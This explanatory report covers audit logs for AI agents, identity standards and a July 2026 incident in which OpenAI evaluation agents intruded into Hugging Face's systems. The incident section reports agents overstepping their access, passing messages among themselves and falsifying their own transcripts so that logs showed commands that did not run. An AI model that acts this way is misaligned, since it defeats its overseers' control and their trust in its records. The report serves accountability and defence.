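In open environments, the agents share no governing authority. If the purchasing agent orders from an unfamiliar website, the firm can't make the site keep a log, sign a receipt or answer an auditor. The firm can still keep its own witnessed log, attach verifiable credentials to its agent's requests, and limit what the agent may buy from unfamiliar sellers. It can also refuse to deal with any counterparty that doesn't sign receipts, though that may rule out most of the suppliers it wants to reach.

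Even counting witnesses is unreliable here, because one party can run all seven under different names (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. The threshold of five cosignatures protects B only if B knows that different organisations run the witnesses.

Technical standards for decentralised identities exist, but agents have no widely trusted issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. They note that no single body has both the standing and the funding to do the same for agents.

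A deployment's setting can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A firm might start with an agent that emails human salespeople. If a supplier then installs its own agent to answer, the firm is dealing with software it does not govern, and its internal logging rules cover only its own side of the conversation.

### Records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two companies shared no identity system or log covering those agents, so investigators had to assemble the record afterwards.

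Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes analysing the attacker's "full" action log, which held more than 17,000 recorded events. The disclosure also mentions tens of thousands of automated actions, so "full" may have meant everything Hugging Face had recovered rather than everything the agents did. When it published the disclosure, the company did not yet know which model had powered the agents.

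Hugging Face published its next account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company explains that it made its reconstruction from some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Neither company owned the machine, and the evidence there survived only because Hugging Face reached it during its response.

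*halo-record* points out that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to get through the records. Hugging Face used language models for the analysis, but commercial providers' safety filters rejected requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company, a protection that an auditor of any agent's log might want.

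OpenAI held a different set of records. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. In its technical report, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave, says in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company deleted the messages around this time. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI kept a copy and cleared the live service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion happened between 11 and 13 July.

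Until early July, many research tasks used the same credential for the package server, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had made a request. OpenAI removed it from new tasks on 5 and 6 July, a change consistent with Reid and colleagues' advice to give each agent its own identity.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. It found Hugging Face credentials in its own records and asked the company to revoke them. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. The credentials appeared in both companies' records, much as a payment number appears in both A's log and G's, so the companies were able to connect their investigations on 20 July. Nobody had planned this, and OpenAI's request would not have exposed the link if the agents had used credentials that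 OpenAI never found.

An outside team working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the company's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the team received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

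The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and looked for ways to edit or delete them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agent had falsified something. One technique made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but it is direct evidence that an agent's log can contain an invented action. If an agent had falsified the entry for a command that reached Hugging Face, a record kept there could have exposed it.

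The message board was a useful cross-check because it was separate from the transcripts, although the same agents had written the messages. The investigators still depended on OpenAI for both. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

Several things remained unresolved:

- A small fraction of the relevant messages and activity was missing from the data.
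- The team had to reconstruct the timestamps in its charts, which may contain small errors.
- Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the team didn't know why.
- The volume of text forced the team to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.
- Checking OpenAI's own report was outside the investigation's scope.

OpenAI also set the range of dates and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Few firms could afford to spend that much investigating a disputed invoice, which is a good reason to agree on shared identifiers and signed segments before anything goes wrong.

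### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, under a July 2026 amendment this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that screens job applicants probably does, but one that orders filter cartridges probably doesn't.

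Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who must write them. Under this provision alone, the operator's own harness can therefore write the whole log.

The more detailed standards were still unfinished in September 2026:

| Document | Status in September 2026 | Does it require a second writer? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging | Final draft | Unknown, because Zhao and colleagues could not obtain the text |
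| prEN 18229-1, a European standard for logging | Under approval | Unknown, for the same reason |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS), an IETF draft | First version from a working group, still in progress | No |

AIMS has advanced further in the IETF than the individual drafts by Sharif, Stone and Sahu, but it creates no legal duty. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, including the action the agent requested. The record need not include the details that determine the action's effect, so a minimal record could show that the agent requested a payment without showing the amount or payee.

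The draft is stricter about approvals. A click in the agent's chat window doesn't count as authorisation unless it is tied to a permission from an authorisation server. That server could keep a second record of approvals, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but AIMS doesn't require anyone to compare the server's log with the agent's. If the firm runs the server, the supplier would also have reason to want a record from someone else.

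Private standards may have an effect sooner. Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of the whole chain of an agent's actions. Kuan says the logs must also be tamper-evident. Neither requirement would reveal a payment the harness never logged.

Zhao and colleagues want future guidance to adopt their proposal for a second writer and routine reconciliation. Until a standard requires them, the supplier and the bank can include them in their contracts with the firm. The bank already keeps its own list of payments, so the contract would mainly need to cover signed receipts, shared payment numbers and a deadline for reporting differences.
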